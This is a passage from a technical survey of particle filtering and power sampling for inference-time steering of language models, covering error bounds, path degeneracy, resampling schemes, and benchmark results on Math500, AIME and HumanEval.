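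The target-averaged condition also has an advantage over variance-based analyses. Golowich and colleagues construct a case where C_act and C_χ² are both at most 2, but the variance of the running estimate of the normalising constant is at least (2^{H/2} − 2)/N for even H. The reference model takes a certain path with probability 2^{−H/2}, and the PRM increasingly overrates that path until halfway through the answer, after which the error gradually shrinks. At H = 100, the path has a probability of about 10^−15, so a filter with a thousand particles will practically never sample it. A proof that relied on the variance would still require exponentially many particles because of this path.

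### A few scores that are far too low

Rare errors can also dominate the chi-squared error. Suppose a PRM is perfect except that, at each step before the last, it scores one in 10,000 of the target's partial answers 100 million times too low. The average of V*/V̂ is then about 10,000. With H = 100 and C_act = 2, the bound is 20 billion particles, compared with 2 million for a perfect PRM, even though losing the underrated answers would barely change the output.

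Golowich and colleagues handle such heavy-tailed errors with a second bound. For any M ≥ 1, let Cov_M(h) be the target's probability of partial answers whose probability under the PRM's intermediate target is at most 1/M of the correct value. SMC's total variation error is at most

H·√(M·C_act/N) + Σ_h Cov_M(h)

where the sum runs over the steps before the last. In the example, with M = 1, the sum is about 0.01, and 2.5 million particles bring the total to 0.1. The size of the rare errors no longer matters, only how often they occur.

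At a fixed M, the second term does not shrink as N grows. It may also count the same loss many times. If the PRM wrongly scores the same 1% of target answers near zero at every step, the sum over 99 steps is 0.99 and the bound is nearly vacuous, even though a large filter would lose only that 1%.

### Why plain SMC errs even with a perfect PRM

The bound grows with H even when the PRM is perfect, and Golowich and colleagues show that some growth is unavoidable for plain SMC. In their example, an answer from the reference model is a sequence of H fair coin tosses, and each head doubles the answer's weight, so each toss is heads with probability 2/3 under the target. If A of the N particles get heads at some step, the expected share of heads after resampling is 2A/(N + A). The total weight in the denominator also increases with A, so this share, averaged over A, is about 4/(27N) below 2/3.

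The deficit is the same at every toss, so over H tosses it lowers the expected number of heads by about 4H/(27N). The number of heads in the target fluctuates by about 0.47·√H, so N must grow in proportion to √H to keep the deficit small by comparison. An error of 0.1 requires about 13 particles for 100 tosses and about 125 for 10,000. The general bound requires 1.3 million particles for 100 tosses, so the number actually needed can be far smaller than the bound.

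Rejection sampling removes this bias. The variant SMC-RS picks a random particle from the previous step, extends it with the reference model, and accepts the result with probability V̂(new)/(η·V̂(old)). It repeats this until it has N accepted particles. Here η is a constant at least as large as the biggest increase in score that one step can cause. Whether SMC-RS accepts an extension depends only on that particle's own scores, so the other particles no longer distort the choice. The error is at most

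(1/√N)·Σ_h √χ²_h

With a perfect PRM this is zero, and even one particle gives an exact sample. For H = 100 and χ²_h = 0.01 at every step, 10,000 particles are enough for an error of 0.1, while the bound for plain SMC requires 2 million. At χ²_h = 1, the advantage shrinks to a factor of 4, with 1 million particles against 4 million. Each accepted particle takes up to roughly η draws, which is a large number if the PRM's score sometimes jumps sharply.

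Another modification runs plain SMC, then accepts the finished run with probability proportional to its estimate Ẑ and otherwise starts again. This weights runs almost exactly in proportion to Ẑ, as the proof of the main bound requires. If every score is within a known factor G of the true value, the number of particles needs to grow only as H·ln(H/δ) for an error of δ, instead of H²/δ². But the number also grows as G⁴, and G is unknown in practice.

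### The cost of not looking ahead

Plain SMC and SMC-RS both choose their particles at step h from the scores available up to that step. Golowich and colleagues call such methods myopic and prove a limit for all of them. If the PRM may be wrong by a factor of up to e³, or about 20, no myopic method with at most

ln H/(4·ln ln H)

particles works on every problem with sufficiently many steps, even if C_act is 2. For some problem there is a set of answers that has at least half of the target's probability but less than H^{−1/5} of the method's. The result allows the method unlimited computation and access to every score up to the current step.

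The proof builds on the example of the late PRM. Suppose the target favours one of two options at a step, but the PRM reveals which one only later. A method with one particle must choose before that information arrives, while a method with two can keep both options open. Golowich and colleagues extend the delay over a block of steps and place a smaller version of the same problem inside the block. If a method with N particles divides them between the two options, each option has at most N − 1 particles to solve the inner problem. If it commits all of them to one option, it chooses wrongly half the time. The errors add up when the block is repeated many times.

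The formula gives a lower bound of just 1.3 particles for an answer with a million steps, and the bound reaches two only at about 200 billion steps. Even this slow growth matters, because with a perfect PRM a single particle is enough at any length. The true requirement lies somewhere between this logarithmic lower bound and the much larger polynomial upper bounds, but nobody has yet determined where. The lower bound does not cover methods that look ahead at later scores or go back and delete steps.

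### Testing the theory by switching prompts

In most language tasks, the true values V* are unknown, so the theory is hard to check. Golowich and colleagues avoided this problem by using Qwen3-0.6B as both the reference and the target, with a different prompt for each. The tilt is the ratio of an answer's probabilities under the two prompts, and V* for a partial answer is the same ratio for its tokens so far. Both ratios can be computed exactly, and samples from the target are easy to get for comparison.

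To test the effect of PRM accuracy, they used the same story-writing prompt for the reference and the target, but gave the PRM a bias towards another style, such as a news article. This bias faded to zero by the last of 64 tokens. They created 50 such PRMs and ran SMC 200 times with each, using 32 particles per run. Sampling error increased with the divergence of the correct intermediate target from the PRM's, with a correlation of 0.81 in the main experiment.

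To test coverage, they made the PRM perfect and varied the target prompt across 50 styles, with answers of 32 tokens. The sampling error was larger when the target was further from the reference model. In a third experiment, the error fell as they increased the number of particles from 2 to 128, and SMC did better than both best-of-N and a step-by-step sampler that used the PRM without resampling. The comparison with best-of-N is not very informative, since best-of-N picks the answer with the highest tilt and is not meant to reproduce the target.

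These experiments support the theory's qualitative predictions but do not test the bound. Golowich and colleagues could not measure C_act, the largest ratio over all possible steps, so they used the average KL divergence per token instead. They also replaced the chi-squared error with a KL divergence because their chi-squared estimates were too noisy. The chi-squared values in these experiments were far larger than the number of particles, so the bound exceeded 1 and guaranteed nothing. Their measure of sampling error compares only the average log-probabilities of tokens under the two prompts, which can match even when the distributions differ.

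### Mathematics problems

Earlier work reported that particle filtering beats best-of-N on mathematics benchmarks on average. Golowich and colleagues tested whether it also does so on individual problems. They used a small Qwen2.5 model to write solutions to Math500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and a 7-billion-parameter PRM to score them. Each step was a block of up to 64 tokens, which they cut off at the last line break, full stop or similar mark because the PRM's scores were often unreliable mid-sentence or mid-formula. Each method ran 100 times per problem with N = 32, returning the highest-scoring solution each time.

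SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-N on the vast majority of the problems. It also did better on most problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a harder competition. A solution of 2,048 tokens has at least 32 blocks, and with C_act = 2 and C_χ² = 1, the bound on the total variation error for 32 particles is about 11. Total variation can never exceed 1, so the theory does not explain SMC's success here.

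In a further experiment, Golowich and colleagues varied the PRM's inverse temperature, λ, on ten of the Math500 problems. A higher λ makes the PRM's scores more extreme. They then compared the estimated chi-squared error with the accuracy of a random final particle. A larger error often went with higher accuracy, contrary to what the theory would suggest. They suspect that extreme scores are better at removing incorrect partial solutions but also remove some of the correct ones that the target should contain.

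The problem with methods A and B shows how this can happen. Let the target now be the reference model conditioned on a correct answer, so that the true values are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Suppose the filter has many particles and resamples after the choice of method, but no reliable check of finished answers is available. The choice of λ then has these effects:

| PRM scores for A and B | λ | Particles using A | Chi-squared error | Correct answers |
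|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 (exact) | 1 | 90% | 0 | 82% |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 3 | 99.9% | 7.1 | 90% |

Setting λ = 3 cubes the odds that the PRM assigns to success. The filter then returns almost no answers that use method B, although 10% of the target's answers do, so the chi-squared error rises. Accuracy also rises, because most attempts with method B fail. The theorem assumes that the last score is the true reward, which would remove the failed attempts at the end, but in the mathematics experiments the finished solutions had only the PRM's imperfect score.

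More extreme scores do not always help. If the PRM wrongly scores A at 0.4 and B at 0.6, 42% of the answers are correct at λ = 1 but only 28% at λ = 3. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) similarly recommends treating the exponent on a verifier's scores as a measure of how far to trust the verifier, because a larger exponent amplifies both good guidance and errors. Golowich and colleagues' experiment therefore does not show that less accurate PRMs are better. It varied one setting of one PRM on ten problems, and that PRM may have ranked partial solutions well.

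### When accurate sampling is the right goal

For a pass/fail task, sampling accurately from the target is sufficient for a high success rate but not necessary. Every answer in the target is correct, so a sampler with a total variation error of 0.1 is right at least 90% of the time. But a sampler can also be right every time with an error of almost 1, if it always returns the same correct solution and that solution has only a millionth of the target's probability. Such a sampler is good enough for someone who needs one correct answer to a mathematics problem.

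It matters when we need the right proportions, for example to estimate how often the steered model would refuse a request or to preserve the variety of its answers. The tilted target also limits how much the reward can change the model's behaviour. A filter with more extreme scores behaves as if β were smaller, so it relies more on the PRM and is more likely to return answers that the PRM overrates. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives this as one reason to aim for sampling instead of the highest score, citing experiments in *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2025). It also constructs a case in which methods designed to maximize the reward get less of it than a sampler does, even with a perfect PRM.

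Golowich and colleagues suggest a weaker goal for problem solving: covering part of the target's probability without matching all of it. No one has yet proved a guarantee of this kind that explains the results on Math500. Their lower bound for myopic methods already applies to a version of this goal, because it describes a sampler that almost never reaches a set with half of the target's probability.

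## Particle filters misled by early scores in mathematical reasoning

With only 32 particles, a filter for mathematics problems depends heavily on the PRM's first few scores. If the PRM scores a wrong approach too highly early on, the filter may copy it until no other approach remains, and later scores cannot bring the others back.

### The filter of Puri and colleagues

Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *Rollout Roulette*, proposed particle filtering to address a weakness of beam search, which keeps only the highest-scoring partial solutions at each step. In one real example, the PRM scored the first step of a correct solution below the first step of a wrong one, so beam search would have permanently discarded the correct solution. A particle filter resamples at random, so a lower-scoring solution has a chance to survive.

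Each method got 32 solutions per problem and used a 7-billion-parameter PRM. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the particle filter solved 79.3% of Math500, compared with 76.2% for beam search and 67.8% for best-of-N. On AIME 2024, the filter solved 6 of the 30 problems and beam search solved 5. With the stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the filter's lead over beam search on Math500 was only 0.8 points, or four problems.

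The filter's target distribution multiplies the reference model's probability by the PRM's score at every step. The intermediate scores cancel in the SMC method of the previous section but not here, so the filter's target differs from the tilted target. A solution that scores 0.9 for 20 steps gains 10.5 times as much weight as one that scores 0.8, even if the PRM later rates the two equally. Adding particles does not remove the PRM's early errors, because they are part of the target.

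### Even weights and few ancestors

Resampling prevents weight collapse by replacing unequal weights with equal ones. But the copies it makes share everything written so far, so each round can reduce the number of different beginnings among the samples, a problem statisticians call path degeneracy.

Suppose eight particles have eight different first steps. The PRM gives one of them a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1, and all weights are equal in later rounds. After each round, the filter makes eight independent draws from the pool, a scheme known as multinomial resampling. A first step with a share s of the total weight survives a round with probability 1 − (1 − s)^8. The average number that survive the first round is therefore

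[1 − (7/9)^8] + 7·[1 − (8/9)^8] ≈ 5.1

| Round | ESS before resampling | ESS after resampling | Average number of first steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 8 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 1.9 |

After eight rounds, all particles share one first step in 30% of runs, and the first step with the double weight has disappeared in 61%. Most of this loss comes from chance, since equal weights in every round would also leave about 1.9 first steps. Systematic resampling avoids much of this loss. It uses a single random number and evenly spaced pointers, so each particle gets its expected number of copies, rounded up or down. It keeps 7.2 first steps on average in the first round and loses none while the weights are equal.

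A misleading score does more harm if it persists. Suppose the descendants of the favoured first step keep scoring twice as high as the others, and the filter counts that score again at every step. In a large pool that starts with eight equally common first steps, the favoured one makes up 22% of the particles after one round, 53% after three and 97% after eight. The ESS never falls below eight ninths of the pool size, so checking for a drop below half the pool size would not reveal the problem. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that any ESS value is compatible with any number of surviving ancestors.

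*Efficient particle-based online smoothing in general hidden Markov models* (2014) describes the resulting family tree as a short crown on a long trunk. It cites a bound for certain well-behaved models: with N particles, the average distance back to the common ancestor is at most proportional to N·ln N, however long the filter runs. Estimates for steps before that ancestor rest on practically a single draw. *Path storage in the particle filter* (2013) notes that such trees have the advantage of taking little memory to store.

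When N particles have equal weights and are resampled by independent draws, any two have the same parent with probability 1/N, so their most recent common ancestor is N rounds back on average. With 32 particles, two 200-step solutions would typically share most of their text.

*Sequential Monte Carlo Methods for System Identification* (2015) explains that path degeneracy does not directly affect estimates of the current state, which is what a weather forecast needs. In a mathematical solution, however, the whole path matters, because a wrong substitution in the second line can invalidate everything after it.

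### How overconfident the PRMs are

In *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025, presented at ICML 2026), Giannone, Xu and colleagues measured the PRM's early errors. They sampled completions of 1,000-token partial solutions to 128 Math500 problems to estimate each partial solution's chance of reaching a correct answer. The PRM's scores were consistently higher than these estimates, and a weaker PRM's scores were even more inflated.

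An overconfident PRM misleads the filter when it overrates some partial solutions much more than others. Overrating them all by the same factor leaves resampling unchanged. If the PRM rated everything near 0.9, the filter would discriminate too little between good and bad solutions. Converting scores to weights can also magnify small differences. Ahmadi and colleagues, following the filter of Puri and colleagues, turn a score p into the odds p/(1 − p), so a score of 0.99 gets eleven times the weight of a score of 0.90.

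The weights themselves provide more direct evidence. On AIME problems, Giannone and colleagues found that the variance of the weights rose rapidly during the first 50 steps of plain filtering, and that accuracy was higher where the ESS was higher. That correlation might partly reflect other differences between runs, such as the method or number of particles.

The paper identifies two root causes. Overconfident scores remove variety from the pool of partial solutions, and the filter evaluates each one only by its current score, without testing where it leads.

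### Entropic annealing and lookahead modulation

Their method, Entropic Particle Filtering, addresses the first cause by flattening the weights when the ESS is low. This step, entropic annealing, operates during the first half of the solution. If the ESS is at most half of N, it computes a temperature

τ = max(1, (N/ESS)·(1 − t/T))

where t is the current step and T is the maximum number of steps. It then raises every weight to the power 1/τ.

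Suppose one of eight particles has a weight of 10 and the others have a weight of 1. The heavy particle has 59% of the total weight, and the ESS is 2.7. One tenth of the way through, τ is 2.67, which reduces the heavy weight from 10 to 2.4 and its share to 25%. The ESS rises to 7.0. But in the earlier example, where one first step had twice the weight of the others, the ESS never fell below 7.1, so annealing would not have started and the method would have relied on its other component, systematic resampling.

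Annealing changes the distribution that the filter samples from. The heavy particle should count ten times as much as each of the others, but annealing reduces this ratio by a factor of about four, and the filter never restores it. Adding particles does not correct this, because τ depends on the ratio ESS/N, which approaches a constant as the pool grows. The change may help if the early score was wrong, but annealing weakens correct scores too.

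Golowich and colleagues often got higher accuracy by making PRM scores more extreme at every step. Annealing weakens the scores only early, when the PRM has the least of the solution to score, so their result doesn't necessarily conflict with it.

Lookahead modulation addresses the second cause. When the ESS is low, the filter extends each particle by one trial step, scores the result and multiplies the particle's weight by that score. It then resamples and discards the trial steps. This would help with the PRM from the previous section whose scores were accurate but one step late, but not if a mistake takes ten steps to show.

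The idea comes from the auxiliary particle filter, a standard statistical method that divides out the lookahead factor after resampling. Giannone and colleagues' algorithm omits that correction, so the lookahead scores also change the target distribution.

### Gains by benchmark and number of particles

On 128-problem subsets of four benchmarks, annealing helped Qwen2.5-1.5B most on Math500, where accuracy rose from 60.2% to 66.4%. Annealing made no difference on GSM8K, where plain filtering already solved 93.8% of problems. With Qwen2.5-7B, the gain on Math500 was only 0.8 points, or one problem.

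The AIME results show how the gain from annealing depends on the number of particles. Each entry gives the percentage of problems solved by plain filtering, then by filtering with annealing, averaged over five runs. One problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

| Model and test | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2024 | 6 / 3 | 6 / 3 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 20 | 13 / 20 |
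| Qwen2.5-7B, 2024 | 16 / 13 | 20 / 16 | 16 / 20 | 26 / 26 | 30 / 30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2025 | 3 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 3 / 10 | 4 / 10 | 11 / 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2025 | 16 / 20 | 20 / 23 | 16 / 23 | 23 / 26 | 20 / 33 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 2025 | 20 / 15 | 20 / 23 | 13 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 26 |

Giannone and colleagues write that their method helps most with few particles, but these accuracies do not bear that out. With two particles, annealing did worse than plain filtering in four of the five rows. The claim fits a different measure, the reward of the final answers, which on AIME 2025 rose by between 8% and 50%. (Their annealing results for Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024 are identical to those for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2025 at all five pool sizes, which may be a copying error.)

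Annealing helped when the model had room for longer solutions. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.0% of AIME 2025 with plain filtering and 18.9% with annealing. With a limit of 12,000 tokens, it solved 26.6% with plain filtering, 28.8% with best-of-N, and 38.9% with annealing. Plain filtering tended to settle on short solutions, whereas annealing produced both short and long ones.

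Longer solutions also take more time, so runs with the same number of particles can differ in computation. On AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-1.5B and 32 particles, plain filtering took an average of 198 seconds per problem and annealing took 272. Adding lookahead to annealing raised the time to 304 seconds, but with only 8 particles this combination took 54 seconds and performed about as well as annealing alone with 32.

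Some of the gain could come from the switch to systematic resampling rather than from annealing, because the plain filter is described as using multinomial resampling.

### Keeping lineages through unequal weights

Ahmadi and colleagues try to preserve ancestors directly in diffusion language models, which start from fully masked text and fill in several positions at a time. Their filter uses 16 particles and can resample after each block of 32 tokens. In the main experiments, a particle's weight is the product of the model's own confidence scores for the tokens it has filled in. With multinomial resampling on GSM8K, an average of 5.2 of the 16 original lineages survived in LLaDA-1.5 and only 1.1 in Dream-7B.

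Their first change is to use Chopthin, a resampling rule that Axel Gandy and F. Din-Houn Lau published in 2016. It splits heavy particles into copies and removes some light ones at random, but leaves the remaining weights unequal and carries them forward. The largest weight it returns is at most 5.8 times the smallest, which keeps the ESS at N/2 or above. If the weights differ by a factor of less than 2.9, Chopthin changes nothing. In the eight-particle example, all eight first steps would therefore survive, and the favoured one would have double weight instead of extra copies. The combined weight of a particle's descendants equals, on average, the particle's own weight, so Chopthin by itself leaves the target unchanged.

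The second change does alter the target. Before resampling, the method raises every weight to at least 1/N of the largest, because a weight that is a product over many tokens can become so small that the particle's lineage is almost certain to disappear. This floor has little effect when the weights are even and much more when they have collapsed. The raised particles together always weigh less than the heaviest one, and with 16 particles the floor can shift at most 48% of the total weight. For LLaDA-1.5 on GSM8K, the raised particles held 5.7% on average. Both figures are for a single block boundary, but the raised weights carry forward, so the changes can add up over eight blocks.

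The next table compares multinomial resampling with the combined method. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of the 16 final answers is correct. Accuracy is the share for which the answer selected by a separate reward model is correct. HumanEval is a set of Python programming problems.

| Model and test | Lineages left of 16 | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5, Math500 | 2.7 / 7.0 | 54.2% / 63.6% | 49.0% / 52.4% |
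| LLaDA-1.5, GSM8K | 5.2 / 10.0 | 90.8% / 94.2% | 88.2% / 90.5% |
| Dream-7B, Math500 | 1.6 / 5.4 | 44.2% / 58.8% | 41.8% / 46.8% |
| Dream-7B, GSM8K | 1.1 / 4.4 | 78.5% / 89.9% | 78.2% / 86.7% |
| Dream-7B, HumanEval | 1.3 / 4.7 | 49.4% / 75.0% | 48.8% / 67.1% |

For LLaDA-1.5 on GSM8K, systematic resampling alone left coverage at 90.8%. Chopthin alone raised it to 92.9%, and the floor brought it to 94.2%. This suggests that switching to systematic resampling may not explain much of the gain from annealing, although the models and weights were different.

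The benefits were smaller when a PRM supplied the weights, as in the filter of Puri and colleagues. Coverage rose by 1.8 to 5.0 points in the four comparisons, but accuracy changed by only −1.0 to +1.2 points, always within the margin of error. A more varied pool also requires a good way to choose the final answer. When the answer on GSM8K was chosen by Dream-7B's own confidence, preserving lineages reduced accuracy from 77.6% to 70.6%, because the model had little confidence in many of the extra lineages.

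### Changing the copies after resampling

Another remedy, called rejuvenation, changes the copies that resampling makes. In a Metropolis–Hastings move, the sampler proposes a random change to a particle and accepts it with a probability that leaves the target distribution unchanged.

*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) added such moves to a filter with 16 particles. After resampling, the method proposes a new version of the latest block for each copy with low reward. It decides whether to accept the new version by generating two short continuations of each version and comparing the versions' estimated prospects.

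These moves do not preserve the filter's target distribution because they have a different target, a choice made to limit computation in the filtering stage. The moves also start only from low-reward particles, so a particle can move from low reward to high but never from high to low. This favours high rewards more than applying the moves to every particle would.

The full method solved 79.0% of Math500 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 71.0% for a filter that used the same reward without moves or lookahead. With DeepSeek-Math-7B, it solved 60.4%, compared with 51.6% for the filter. The comparison does not show how much the moves or the lookahead contributes separately, because it removes both together. Gains on HumanEval were also large, but the reward there came from running unit tests. Ahmadi and colleagues avoided using the tests shown in the prompts to select answers, because those tests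 also appear among the ones used for grading.

Rejuvenation also cannot restore lost ancestors here, because each move rewrites only the latest block. In the mathematics experiments, a block had 512 tokens and a solution had at most six blocks. Once every particle has the same first block and the filter has moved on to the second, no move can change the first block.

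## Power sampling, where the reward is the model's own probability

The filters in the last section went wrong largely because a process reward model misjudged partial answers. Power sampling does without a reward model. Its target is the reference model's own distribution over complete answers, raised to a power α > 1 and rescaled to sum to one:

π_α(y) = π_ref(y)^α / Σ_{y′} π_ref(y′)^α

Since π_ref(y)^α equals π_ref(y)·exp((α − 1)·ln π_ref(y)), the power distribution is a tilted target with reward r(y) = ln π_ref(y) and 1/β = α − 1. At α = 4, a common choice, β is 1/3. The sampler can compute this reward exactly for both partial and complete answers.

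In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) proposed this target for reasoning problems. They hypothesized that reinforcement learning mostly "sharpens" a model, concentrating its probability on answers that were already likely. If so, sampling from a sharpened distribution should bring similar gains without training. However, likelihood is only a proxy for correctness.

### Why a lower temperature gives a different distribution

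Lowering a model's sampling temperature to 1/α looks like the same operation. It raises the probability of each possible next token to the power α, but it rescales at every token instead of once over whole answers. Write the sum that it divides by as

Z_t(y_{<t}) = Σ_v π_ref(v | y_{<t})^α

where y_{<t} is the text before token t and v runs over the vocabulary. Multiplying the token probabilities together shows that low-temperature sampling produces the answer y with probability

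q(y) = π_ref(y)^α / Π_t Z_t(y_{<t})

The power distribution is therefore proportional to q(y)·Π_t Z_t(y_{<t}). Z_t is 1 where the model is certain of the next token and smaller where it is unsure. Low-temperature sampling leaves this product out, so compared with the power distribution, it produces too many answers that pass through positions where the model is unsure.

Karan and Du illustrate the difference with two-token answers, but their probabilities add up to only 0.90. In the following version they add up to 1. The first token is A with probability 0.4 or B with probability 0.6. C always follows A, while C and D are equally likely after B. At α = 4:

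| Answer | Reference model | Temperature 1/4 | Product of Z_t | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 0.40 | 0.165 | 0.155 | 0.612 |
| BC | 0.30 | 0.418 | 0.019 | 0.194 |
| BD | 0.30 | 0.418 | 0.019 | 0.194 |

Low temperature makes A less common than in the reference model because B is the more likely first token, whereas the power distribution makes A more common because AC is the most likely complete answer.

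Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling* (a different paper with the same main title), prove that low-temperature sampling and the power distribution can be almost disjoint even for two tokens. Suppose token A has probability 0.2 and a single continuation, while token B has probability 0.8 spread evenly over 100 continuations. At α = 4, low-temperature sampling starts with A 0.4% of the time, while sampling from the power distribution starts with A 99.97% of the time. Karan and Du regard this preference for A as a form of planning ahead, since it avoids tokens that lead only to unlikely answers. But B's 100 continuations could all be wordings of one correct solution, and the power distribution would penalize them just as heavily.

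### The best proposal that does not look ahead

Drawing whole answers from the reference model and weighting them by π_ref(y)^{α−1} fails for long answers because the spread of the weights compounds with every token. If each token is an independent choice between options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, then at α = 4, 1 + χ² is 1.11 for one token and about 37,000 for a hundred tokens.

A sampler can do better by drawing each token from another distribution q and correcting the weight as it goes. Let p(v) be the reference model's probability for the next token v. The weight then gains a factor of p(v)^α/q(v). Its average under q is Σ_v p(v)^α, which is Z_t whatever q is, so minimizing its variance means minimizing its mean square:

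E_q[(p^α/q)²] = Σ_v p(v)^{2α}/q(v) ≥ (Σ_v p(v)^α)² = Z_t²

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and it becomes an equality only if p(v)^α/q(v) is the same for every token. The best q is therefore p^α/Z_t, which is ordinary sampling at temperature 1/α. Every token then contributes the same factor, Z_t, so the variance of the next weight given the text so far is zero. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a Lagrange multiplier. In the example with independent tokens, Z_t does not depend on the earlier text, so this proposal removes the weight problem completely.

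In real text Z_t does depend on the earlier text. After T tokens without resampling, the log-weight is

ln w = Σ_t ln Z_t = −(α − 1)·Σ_t H_α

where H_α is the Rényi entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of how uncertain the model is at that point. At α = 4, a choice between two equally likely tokens multiplies the weight by 1/8. A particle that has passed through ten more such choices than another has about a billionth of its weight. Longer answers add more terms to the sum, so the gaps between particles tend to widen with length. Like Snyder's proposal for weather-type filters, this one can slow the collapse without preventing it.

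The theorem covers only proposals that depend on the text so far. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) instead estimates how concentrated the continuations of each candidate token are, and reports more than ten times lower latency than the Markov chain method described next.

### The Markov chain sampler

Karan and Du avoid weights by revising a single answer. Their sampler generates 192 tokens at a time, at temperature 1/α, and makes ten Metropolis–Hastings moves after each block. In each move, it regenerates the text so far from a random position onward, then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that preserves the power distribution. With this proposal, the acceptance probability is the product of Z_t over the new tokens divided by the product over the old ones, capped at 1.

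Weight collapse cannot happen in a single chain, but the chain may need far more than ten moves to reach its target. Zhou and colleagues note that a random cut seldom revisits an early decision, such as the choice of proof strategy. If that decision falls in the first 20 tokens of a 768-token answer, the ten moves after the last block have only a 23% chance of including a cut that early.

On Math500, the sampler raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%. Lowering the temperature alone raised it to 69.0%, so the sequence-level target accounts for 5.8 of the 25.2 points gained. Karan and Du also trained the same model on similar problems with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and it reached 78.5%. On HumanEval, the programming test, power sampling scored 57.3% and GRPO scored 53.7%.

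The largest reported advantage over GRPO, 59.8 points on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, reflects the training run more than the sampling, because GRPO had lowered that model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%. The evidence that power sampling preserves variety is more reliable. When Karan and Du counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was right, power sampling beat GRPO for every k above 1 and matched the original model at large k.

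The method is slow. Karan and Du estimate that it generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary decoding for a typical answer of 679 tokens. Their estimate leaves out the first draft of each block and rounds down the number of rewritten tokens. A fuller formula from Azizi and colleagues gives about 12 times as many. The moves must also run one after another, because each starts from the result of the previous one.

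### Power-SMC

Power-SMC, by Azizi and colleagues, uses sequential Monte Carlo to run the candidates in parallel. It extends 64 particles at temperature 1/α, multiplies each weight by Z_t, and checks the ESS every 64 tokens. If the ESS is below half the number of particles, it uses systematic resampling. At the end it returns one particle, drawn in proportion to the weights.

The method raises the exponent linearly from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens to slow the early collapse. At each increase, it multiplies a particle's weight by the probability of its text so far, raised to the size of the increase. Together these corrections apply the full exponent, so the ramp, unlike the entropic annealing in the last section, leaves the final target unchanged.

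On Math500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the ramp raised accuracy from 74.0% to 76.2% and the ESS at the first check from 14.5 to 27.5. The ESS comparison overstates the ramp's benefit, because the exponent has reached only 2.9 by that check and part of the correction has not yet been applied. Turning resampling off lowered accuracy to 72.6%, while resampling at every check gave 75.2%.

Power-SMC had the highest accuracy of the training-free methods in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. On Math500 it took 1.5 to 3.1 times as long as ordinary decoding, while the Markov chain took 16 to 28 times as long. Power-SMC uses more computation than the chain, since its 64 particles process about 64 times as many tokens as ordinary decoding, compared with 12 times for the chain on an answer of typical length. It still finishes sooner because a graphics processor can advance all the particles together,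 an advantage that would shrink on a server already busy with other requests.

Zhou and colleagues ran their own implementations of these samplers on five models. They also introduced a version of the Markov chain that tends to cut where the model's next-token uncertainty has just jumped, with an acceptance rule that keeps the target the same. These are the Math500 accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Reference model | Temperature 1/α | Markov chain | Power-SMC | Chain with uncertainty cuts |
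|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.9 | 62.3 | 67.4 | 69.8 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.1 | 68.3 | 73.1 | 78.9 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 58.5 | 77.3 | 79.5 | 79.3 | 80.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 42.9 | 45.3 | 49.1 | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| Phi-4-mini | 55.5 | 66.4 | 68.7 | 68.1 | 68.8 |

The lower temperature accounts for most of the gain for every model except Phi-3.5-mini. The samplers in the last three columns share a target distribution, so they would have the same expected accuracy if they all reached it. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their accuracies differ by up to six points, and the chain with uncertainty cuts also produced more likely answers than the original chain. At least one of the samplers must therefore fall short of the target. Two samplers can solve the same share of problems with quite different answers, so similar success rates don't confirm that they sample the same distribution.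 Azizi and colleagues drew that conclusion about Power-SMC and the original chain from their nearly identical success rates over 1 to 16 attempts.

### Chopthin-Consensus

Power-SMC loses lineages, as other filters do. After a resampling step, its 64 particles typically descend from about 14 of the previous ones. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) replaces systematic resampling with Chopthin, the rule from the last section that limits how unequal the weights can be.

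Chopthin can remove a particle only if its weight is below a threshold, which is never above the average weight. Such a particle survives with probability equal to its weight divided by the threshold, so it is at least as likely to survive as under systematic resampling. With the 32 particles used here, the ESS after resampling is at least 13.2.

The second change replaces the final draw of a particle by weight with a vote among distinct solutions. The method merges identical solutions, groups those that remain by final answer, and returns the answer with the largest group. For programs, it groups by behaviour on test inputs that the model has generated.

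Ahmadi and colleagues tested three models on five benchmarks at α = 2. The share of problems with at least one correct particle rose in 13 of the 15 settings, for example from 84.6% to 87.0% on Math500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The full method matched or beat Power-SMC in 14 settings, with gains of up to 10.6 points.

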